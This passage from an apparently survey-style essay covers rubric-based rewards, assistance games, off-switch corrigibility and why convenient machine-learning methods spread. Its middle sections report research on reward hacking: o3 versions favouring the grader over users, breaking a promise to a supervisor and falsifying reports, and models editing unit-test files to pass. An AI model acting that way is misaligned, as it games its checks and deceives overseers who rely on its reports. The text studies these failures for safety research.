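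*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how reward hacking can exploit this familiar weakness of weighted sums. One alternative is to group criteria and award points for a group only when all its criteria are met. A judge giving an overall rating could also treat the unsafe dose as disqualifying, but the trade-off would then depend on the judge rather than on a list of weights that anyone can read.

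Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The table shows scores on 1,000 of these conversations. All three rubric rows use the overall rating.

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
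| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A test that uses rubrics may favour a model trained on them. However, rubric training improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on ratings made without a rubric.

The researchers had a language model write most of the rubrics to avoid the cost of human annotation, and this did not lower the score as long as the model saw a reference answer. Weighting rubric items by importance did not seem to help. Rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full version, a difference small enough to be chance.

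### Separate points or one verdict

Gunjal and colleagues report that the overall rating did best across their tests. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune. Later work has not settled on one method. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still calls summing or averaging the default, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses overall ratings from two judges and gives more weight to the more confident one.

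Judging each criterion separately can require many more judgements. Gunjal and colleagues' training data has an average of 7.5 criteria per question, and the policy writes 16 responses to each question, so separate judging takes about 120 judgements per question, compared with 16 if each response gets one overall rating. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that developers write a rubric once but judge responses at every training step, so it makes sense to use an expensive model to write the rubric and a cheaper one to judge. Its judge scores every criterion separately in a single call, which avoids most of the extra calls.

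*MatrixReward* (2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging all the criteria in one call. Its judge compares responses in pairs, and a group of eight responses contains 28 pairs. Judging the criteria separately took 112 calls per group and 2.00 billion tokens over the whole training run, and the trained model averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks. Judging them together took 28 calls per group and 0.52 billion tokens, and the model averaged 62.23. Two methods that scored each response on its own used only 0.07 billion tokens and averaged 56.09 and 57.42. Judging the criteria together therefore kept most of the gain over these two methods while using 74% fewer tokens than separate calls. But the single call still returned a decision on every criterion, so the comparison doesn't show whether one overall verdict would have done as well.

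### Siding with the grader

Any automatic reward leaves open what a model learns from it. A policy that tries to solve the problem and one that tries to satisfy the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards real solutions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They work at Apollo Research, a safety lab, and OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

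1. Generate thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, stating that the grader prefers one harmless coding style (double quotes, for instance) and that users prefer the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks.
4. Compare how often each copy uses double quotes.

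If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the model has shifted 50 percentage points towards the grader. The two preferences must be opposed because, in early experiments with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run. They tested whether each version favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more in all three comparisons. Preferences changed relatively little in comparisons that didn't include the grader.

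They then tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader favored.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
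| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The run had no safety training, so these percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. It was also a single run, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents and concluded that this did not explain the result. The experiment also doesn't compare checkable rewards with learned ones. A reward model is a grader too, so long training against one might have the same effect.

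### Whether a narrow signal is safer

A defender of RLVR can accept that it neglects many qualities and still prefer it, because a policy trained on a reward that covers everything but is often wrong learns to exploit the errors. This happened with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model and may have happened with user ratings in the GPT-4o update. On this view, developers should use reinforcement learning heavily where the check is reliable and sparingly elsewhere. DeepSeek did roughly this. For tasks such as writing, it relied mainly on human-annotated examples and added only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

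*Physics of RL* offers some theoretical support. In its simplified mathematical model, training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, presumably because attending to the grader helps on all of them, while each specific skill helps on only a few. Training on a narrow set of tasks would then be less likely to produce reward-seeking. Nobody has shown that real training runs follow the model closely enough to rely on this prediction.

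The argument also requires the narrow signal to be reliable, but automatic checks can fail. Redwood Research, a safety organization, rewarded two models for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models shifted towards the grader on a simple coding test. The average shift was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

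A mathematics problem is safer when the policy can't access the stored answer, but the check still covers only the final result, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number earns full reward. For this reason, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) recommends rubrics even for problems with known answers, and describes one that penalizes bad reasoning steps in mathematics. Rubrics let the reward cover more than the final answer, but they also bring back a judge that the policy might learn to exploit.

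## Assistance games, an alternative long thought too costly

Reward models, automatic checkers and rubrics all produce a score, and training then treats that score as the goal. In an assistance game, the goal stays uncertain. A person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does, and it can ask or wait when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work builds on. A game has these elements:

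- a set of states the world can be in, and a rule for how the two players' actions change the state
- a set of actions for each player
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, with a starting probability for each that both players know
- a reward that depends on the state, the actions and the true goal $\theta$, and that both players receive
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

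Only the person sees $\theta$ at the start. Both players then act repeatedly and observe each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes their expected total reward.

Because the players share a reward, the machine is rewarded for asking and the person for teaching whenever this leads to a better result, so neither behaviour has to be specified separately. The definition also contains value judgements. It assumes one person with a fixed goal, whose satisfaction is a single number, so it doesn't cover disagreements between people, and the objections to a single scale of value apply to it too.

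### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to San Jose, and is equally likely to mean the one in California or the one in Costa Rica. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so booking without asking is worth 0.5 on average. Asking first leads to the right booking, but the time and annoyance to the user reduce its value by $c$, to $1-c$. The assistant should ask if $c$ is below 0.5.

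More generally, let $p$ be the probability of the likelier destination and $L$ the harm done by a wrong booking. Booking at once is worth $p-(1-p)L$, so asking is better when

$$c<(1-p)(1+L).$$

If the assistant is 95% sure and a wrong booking does 3 points of harm, it should ask only if $c$ is below 0.2. If it is only 50% sure and the harm is the same, booking at once is worth −1, so it should ask if $c$ is below 1 and do nothing if $c$ is above 1.

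By contrast, a system that fits a reward and then maximizes it as if it were known gains nothing by asking a question, however little effort the question takes. Once it has settled on California, no answer could change the reward it is maximizing. RLHF works this way, although its policy can still learn to ask questions if annotators rate them highly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this approach also misses information the person could teach the robot. In their example, a person first makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, a person working alone would do best to make two paperclips. A robot that takes this as ordinary expert behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. If the robot began by treating all values of $\theta$ as equally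 likely, it then makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

### Why exact solutions are expensive

To plan ahead, the machine has to consider every action the person might take, how each would change its estimate of the goal, and what it would do next. Problems in which several players hold private information are NEXP-complete in general, and general methods for solving them take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because the only private information is the goal. They reduced the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of how a single agent plans with hidden information.

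The reduced problem was still very large. At each step, the planner had to choose an action for the robot and a rule saying what the person would do under every possible goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of combinations as $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A_R|$, where $A_H$ and $A_R$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, and $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals. In the paper's cooking example, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. Two possible recipes give $4^2\times4=64$ combinations, and ten would give about 4.2 million. Malik and colleagues noticed that once the robot's plan is fixed, the planner can compute the person's best response directly. It then has only the robot's four actions to choose from, and the solution is still optimal.

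Planning over all the robot's possible beliefs remains hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues studied a version in which the players meet repeatedly and the person's goal can change between rounds. Their efficient algorithms approach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward of the best pair of policies. In another worst-case result, they proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that problems such as Kemeny's have fast randomized solutions.

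Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that researchers largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because planning under this kind of uncertainty seemed intractable and because the method needs a model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues advocate assistance games, and their account doesn't show that the developers of RLHF considered the method and rejected it because it required too much computation.

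### The noisy-choice assumption

To learn a goal from someone's actions, a machine needs to know how likely each action would be under each goal. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the best action. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the general formula one of the simplest variations on assuming that people are completely rational. It also cites a principled argument that the formula describes the best behaviour for someone who starts out indifferent and can spend only limited effort finding out which action is best.

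Under this assumption, mistakes are random and become rarer the more value they lose, but real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose a person always eats at a nearby café worth 1 because they don't know about one further away worth 5. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives someone with these values only a 1.8% chance of choosing the nearby café on each visit. The machine therefore infers that the person prefers the nearby café, and each further visit strengthens that inference.

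*Human irrationality* (2021) tested a similar case with simulated short-sighted people, along with other kinds of irrationality. The inferred reward was much less accurate when the machine wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice than when it modeled the irrationality correctly. Adjusting $\beta$ to fit the person helps, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that it can't always capture a systematic bias. More encouragingly, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. A better model of people therefore gives a better estimate of what they want.

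### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether assistance games could work at a much larger scale. In their task, based on the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the person's blueprint. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Placing or removing a block earns both players a point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses them a point if it takes the building further from it.

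The researchers first tried PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. PPO did slightly better when they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which made the signal less noisy. They warn that this shortcut changes the goal and could be dangerous, because an assistant could then gain by stopping the person from building.

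AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. For each move, the search works as follows:

1. From the current position, pick an action that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's action from the network's prediction.
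3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the network's predictions about the house.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new position, and add the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. Use the result to update the values of the earlier actions, and repeat.

During training, the search ran 100 times per move, and the network learned to imitate the search's choices. The network gives a probability to each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, so it outputs 11,000 numbers and never has to list $10^{400}$ houses. This is enough for the task because the points for placing a block depend only on which block belongs in that location. Goals whose parts depend on one another would be harder to represent.

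The table shows results with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so most of the extra computation is needed only during training.

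The way the person was simulated also made a measurable difference to how the trained assistant behaved. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Two models made the convenient assumption that people are rational or close to it, and one of them approximated the Boltzmann formula. Both finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. These two models produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

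They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current practice. One predicted what the person would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other also learned from recordings of an expert human helper, like the supervised fine-tuning stage of RLHF. The best simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone. These two assistants reduced that number to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179.

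Finally, 16 people each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in random order. They rated each helper from 1 to 5.

| Helper | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed one wrong block, it sometimes removed the other wrong ones.

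This is direct evidence that the more computationally demanding method changes behaviour, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF because annotators would struggle to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. The assistant also could not ask questions, so the study tested learning by watching. And every participant had an exact blueprint, which people rarely have when they ask a chatbot for help.

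### Applying the idea to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for chatbots. One language model plays a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, since the score depends on the task and not on the user's approval, but it could still gain by fooling the judge.

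Suh, Raj and colleagues came close to this method in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in conversations with simulated users, whose intent was visible to the judges but hidden from the assistant. Only the simulated user varied between training runs. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a language model prompted to play a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. When the simulated user was a model trained on real people's messages, the assistant won 58%. As in Minecraft, a realistic model of people was essential. But the experiment doesn't show how much hiding the intent contributed, because the researchers hid it in every run.

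Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and adds a step at run time to decide whether to ask the user a question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several things the user might mean and simulates the answers to possible questions. The assistant asks only if asking is worth more than acting at once, as in the San Jose example. Exact planning is intractable here, so the method looks only one step ahead.

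Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on cooking tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of the simulated user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the assistant asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as they were given more computation for reasoning. The researchers have not yet tested the method with real users.

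### When the set of goals is wrong

The safety argument for assistance games is that a machine unsure of what a person wants has a reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) derives this by also assuming that the person is somewhat rational. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, stopping it is worth 0, and a person who reviews it decides correctly 90% of the time. Acting without review is worth 0.2 on average, and allowing the review is worth $0.6\times0.9-0.4\times0.1=0.5$. If the machine is certain that the action is good, acting is worth 1 and allowing the review is worth only 0.9. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

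The protection therefore depends on the machine being uncertain about the right things. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with two possible goals in which a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong one can't be corrected in time. The person's most informative move is one they would always make if they had the true goal, but would also make half the time if they had the wrong one. If the robot gives the true goal a 30% chance, seeing this move raises that only to $0.3/(0.3+0.7\times0.5)=46\%$, so the robot completes the wrong structure. Their solution is a robot that expects people to choose actions partly to teach it. In a certain class of games, the person can then communicate any goal in the set in one move, whatever the robot believed before.

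Nothing the assistant does will help if the user's true goal isn't among those it considers. Suppose the user who asked for San Jose means the one in the Philippines, and mentions packing for the tropics. If the assistant considers only California and Costa Rica, and the remark is nine times as likely to come from someone going to Costa Rica as from someone going to California, its confidence in Costa Rica rises from 50% to 90%. The value it places on asking a question falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The remark has made it less willing to ask, even though both of its options are wrong.

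In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by letting the set of goals change. A language model adds possible goals during the conversation, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks, the method matched simulated users' wishes better than methods that did not track goals. Ma and colleagues do not claim that it finds the best solution. A goal that the language model never proposes still does not influence the assistant's actions.

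## Why convenient methods spread and stay

Researchers largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because planning seemed intractable. One team's choice of an easier method affects one system, but when most of a field makes the same choice, newcomers learn that method as the normal way to work and may never compare it with anything else. What the research community rewards must therefore partly explain why convenient methods spread and stay.

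### What influential papers present as valuable

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property it presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them.

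| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

In addition, 68% of the papers mentioned no need in society that the work might serve, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

"Efficiency" here includes speed, low cost, memory use and the amount of data or labels needed, so it is close to tractability but leaves out engineering effort. The 84% shows that influential papers routinely recommend methods for their efficiency. It doesn't show that methods spread for that reason, because at least 80 of the 100 papers must have praised both efficiency and performance. Birhane and colleagues quote a paper that judges loss functions by four criteria: consistency, soundness, mathematical properties such as convexity,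 and computational efficiency. The last two concern tractability, and none of the four concerns whose errors the loss counts most.

Pairs of researchers annotated 40% of the papers twice and agreed on 87% of their decisions about values. Corrected for chance, their agreement was moderate (0.45, where 1 is perfect), though they agreed much better on which values were most common. The figure for performance rose from 87% in the 2021 preprint, as quoted in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), to 96% in the published version, so the exact figures probably depend on how the researchers grouped similar values.

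Birhane and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on their annotations and applied them to all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The values came out in roughly the same order, but most of the classifiers were too inaccurate for this to count as a replication. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science. It leaves to future work whether the values correlate with citations or funding, which would help explain why methods spread.

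Birhane and colleagues use "value" for any property that people consider desirable in a thing, such as speed in an antelope. *Making Intelligence* (2022) takes its notion of neutrality from the philosophy of science and points out that Birhane and colleagues use a different one. Under their broad definition of "value", praise for efficiency is not yet a political commitment. To show that it becomes one, they argue separately that papers use efficiency to build larger systems, which favours those who already have the most computers. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources, and none gave evidence that efficiency helped people with few resources.

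### How a convenient method becomes the standard one

A convenient method could become the standard one in four steps:

1. Researchers find the method easy to run with the machines and skills they have.
2. Programmers make it the default in software libraries.
3. Reviewers expect new work to use it or to compare itself with it.
4. Authors stop stating its assumptions, because readers already know the method.

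The evidence for the first step is mostly historical. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s. But these networks need enormous numbers of simultaneous multiplications, and the processors of the day carried out instructions largely one by one. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, turned out to suit the task. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

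The same chips can hold back other ideas. Capsule networks, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new generation of chips costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that this focus speeds up work that suits the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence the hardware too, by writing algorithms for future machines and giving manufacturers a reason to build them.

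Hooker's argument explains the choice of network designs better than the choice of losses. Worst-group training, Nash learning and the ways of combining rewards use the same matrix multiplications as the standard methods, so graphics chips suit them too. The extra resources they need are mostly labels, judgements, model runs or programming work.

For the second step, Hooker describes how the programming languages LISP and Prolog dominated AI until the mid-1990s. Both suited systems built from logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to program. The research could also have influenced the choice of language, since people who already worked on logic had good reason to prefer a language designed for it.

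A more direct example today is PyTorch, a widely used library whose standard loss functions average over the examples in a batch by default. Programmers can change this with one setting, so the default doesn't make other objectives too hard to compute, but it does let people avoid thinking about whether to average. Several open-source versions of PPO also divide by answer length, which the published formula does not do. This is better evidence that code can spread a value judgement, though it is only a conjecture that programmers copied the division out of habit. A record of how usage changed after libraries changed their defaults would be much stronger evidence.

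Birhane and colleagues report that some reviewers treat beating every earlier system as a necessary contribution, and that researchers reuse the same test datasets for years or decades. A new method can also become a baseline quickly. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and by 2026 teams at Tencent and NVIDIA were measuring their own methods against it, although other researchers had already documented its biases. A common baseline makes results easier to compare, but a paper that rejects the baseline's goal is harder to defend, because its method may score worse on the usual measure by doing what it was designed to do.

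### Assumptions that nobody restates

The fourth step has the most direct evidence. Birhane and colleagues found that the papers they studied consistently measured performance by averaging over individual predictions with equal weights, and that none discussed alternatives. Gauss, by contrast, said openly that squaring errors was a convention.

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper, 2020) contrasts this silence with how carefully researchers state mathematical assumptions. The inventors of batch normalization, a popular way to speed up training, even admitted that one of their simplifying assumptions was false. Cooper's main examples come from fairness research. One paper proved that a classifier could be fairer and more accurate if developers collected more information about disadvantaged groups. The proof may be sound, but the recommendation treats data collection as harmless, even though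 it would increase surveillance of people who are already watched more than others.

Cooper picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it is. The proposed remedy is still practical. Authors should state their normative assumptions, change them, and check whether the conclusion still holds. This is quick to do for the two models compared earlier, since model A is better if every example counts equally and model B is better if every group does.

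RLHF inherited assumptions from several fields. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of measurable preferences from Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The word "reward" came from experiments on animal behaviour. The optimization methods came from control theory, where engineers work with systems that have a clear measure of success, such as how little energy they use. A conversation has no such measure, and people's preferences change over time and with context.

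Lambert and colleagues separate explicit assumptions, which have some theory behind them, from "presumptions", which are habits of practice. Two of these presumptions are that choices between pairs of responses are a suitable basis for human values and that a single model can represent many users. Their paper is a history of ideas, so it shows where these assumptions came from more clearly than why any particular developer accepted them. It also suggests that the four steps don't always happen in order. If Sun and colleagues are right that the early RLHF papers never explained why the Bradley-Terry model should fit human judges, there was no explanation for later authors to leave out.

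In one case, Lambert and colleagues do attribute a method's use to tractability. Developers often reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response because this makes the data easy to optimize. Suppose an annotator rates two responses 5 and 1, and another two 3 and 2. After this reduction, the data shows only which response won each comparison, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. Lambert and colleagues cite Llama 2 as a system that kept this information by taking the size of the margin into account during training.

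They also note that RLHF researchers seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF, but they cite no developer who gave that reason.

### Whether ease of computation is a neutral reason

Philosophers of science have long argued about which considerations may influence the conclusions scientists draw from data. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and many philosophers regarded these as epistemic values, or values that serve knowledge. Under the value-free ideal, scientists may use epistemic values when they draw conclusions, but not social or ethical ones.

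The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that nobody can draw this line, in machine learning or in science generally. One of Johnson's examples is a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as typical simplified the analysis, but it also involved a social judgement about who counts as typical. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* builds on Johnson's argument, calling the value-free ideal in machine learning "dead and buried" and proposing to judge the influence of values by whether the resulting system is adequate for its purpose and setting.

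Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks that Johnson's argument moves too fast, because simplicity can have a mathematical justification. Suppose training picks, from $N$ candidate models, the one with the fewest errors on $n$ random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, every candidate's measured error rate is within $\epsilon$ of its true rate, except with probability $\alpha$, if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2N/\alpha)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

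The chosen model is then at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best candidate. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, a thousand candidates require about 2,440 examples, a million require about 3,820, and $10^{100}$ require about 47,000. A simpler set of models therefore gives the same guarantee with less data, whatever anyone's politics. (The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. It also doesn't explain why very large neural networks, which can fit almost anything, still predict well.)

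This defends simplicity, but ease of computation is a different property. The guarantee concerns the number of errors, which changes in jumps, so the usual training methods can't minimize it directly. Sterkenburg's example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it around the fact that a detector for a local shape is useful in every part of an image. But they trained it on squared error because the training method needed a loss with a smooth slope. Sterkenburg uses Wendy Parker's phrase "epistemically unforced" for such choices, meaning that the pursuit of knowledge did not require those particular choices. Sterkenburg, though a critic of Johnson, thus agrees that considerations other than the pursuit of knowledge enter where researchers adjust a problem to make it tractable.

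Philosophers still disagree about whether convenience is itself a value. Tobias Henschen separates pragmatic reasons from value-laden ones, while Matthew Brown considers pragmatic reasons no less problematic than other non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg cites both and leaves the question open. It becomes less pressing with a distinction Sterkenburg takes from Zina Ward, between values as reasons for a choice and values as things the choice affects. An engineer who averages the loss for speed may have no social reason for doing so, but the average still determines how much errors on a minority count. Ward considers it trivial that choices affect things people care about, but the size of the effect and who it falls on matter. In the test with celebrity photographs, changing the objective more than doubled accuracy on blond men.

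### Other reasons a method can spread

Performance is the most obvious rival explanation, and the 2022 tests of plain weighted sums support it. Commercial interest is another. Among the papers Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with company authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008–09 to 79% in 2018–19. They call this consistent with a concentration of power, but the increase doesn't show that companies changed which methods spread. Companies with a lot of computing power could also use methods that need more of it.

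Birhane and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use gains in efficiency to train larger models or use more data. A laboratory that gets ten times as much computing power may prefer to run the same method on a larger model rather than switch to a more demanding objective. This could explain why a convenient method stays in use long after its alternatives have become feasible.

Scarce data can also keep a convenient method in use. If a public dataset records only a chosen and a rejected response, nobody can use it to study how strongly people preferred one response or which choices came from the same person. People record the data that the convenient method needs, which makes other methods harder to try because the data they need is missing.

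Standard methods also benefit science because other people can check them. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* notes that researchers can't build on work they can't reproduce. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, bias and replicability*, defends the value-free ideal partly on related grounds, arguing that its opponents must accept biased methodological decisions of the kind that contributed to the replication crisis. A researcher who has to use the standard loss has one less way to steer the result. Ohnesorge, in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, accepts that helping a community coordinate can justify a convention, but argues that this is not a sufficient account of conventions. Knowing a standard formula is also of limited use to outsiders if they can't examine what a company trained with it. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote that developers using RLHF had not released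 their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different event that should make researchers switch to an alternative.

| Main reason for using the standard method | Researchers should switch when |
|---|---|
| Computation | a new chip or algorithm makes the alternative cheap |
| Engineering effort | a library offers a ready-made version of the alternative |
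| Data | somebody publishes the data that the alternative needs |
| Performance | the alternative wins a test in which both are equally well tuned |
| Commercial interest | the alternative earns more, with companies switching first |
| Habit | a library changes its default and nothing else changes |

In practice, several of these happen together. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The rise of neural networks fits the first row well because it followed a steep fall in the cost of training, but datasets and software also improved in the same period.

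Dr. GRPO is a clearer test of whether habit keeps a method in use, because it removes GRPO's two known biases without extra computation. If researchers kept the original formula anyway, habit would be a likely reason. But performance may also be a reason, given the formatting failure in NVIDIA's test with software tools.

AI-written code could provide another test, because it reduces engineering effort but leaves the price of human judgements unchanged. It should help most with methods that are hard to program but use ordinary data, such as the linear programs that repair a reward model, and much less with methods that need several annotators for every pair of responses. It could also entrench existing defaults, since a language model that has learned from published code may reproduce the usual loss unless someone asks for another. It is not yet known whether AI-written code has begun to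 change which methods researchers try. Finding out would require counting the objectives used in new papers and code before and after coding agents came into wide use. DPO would be a good method to count because part of its appeal was simplicity. If engineering effort was the main obstacle to RLHF, easier programming should lead some developers back to separate reward models.
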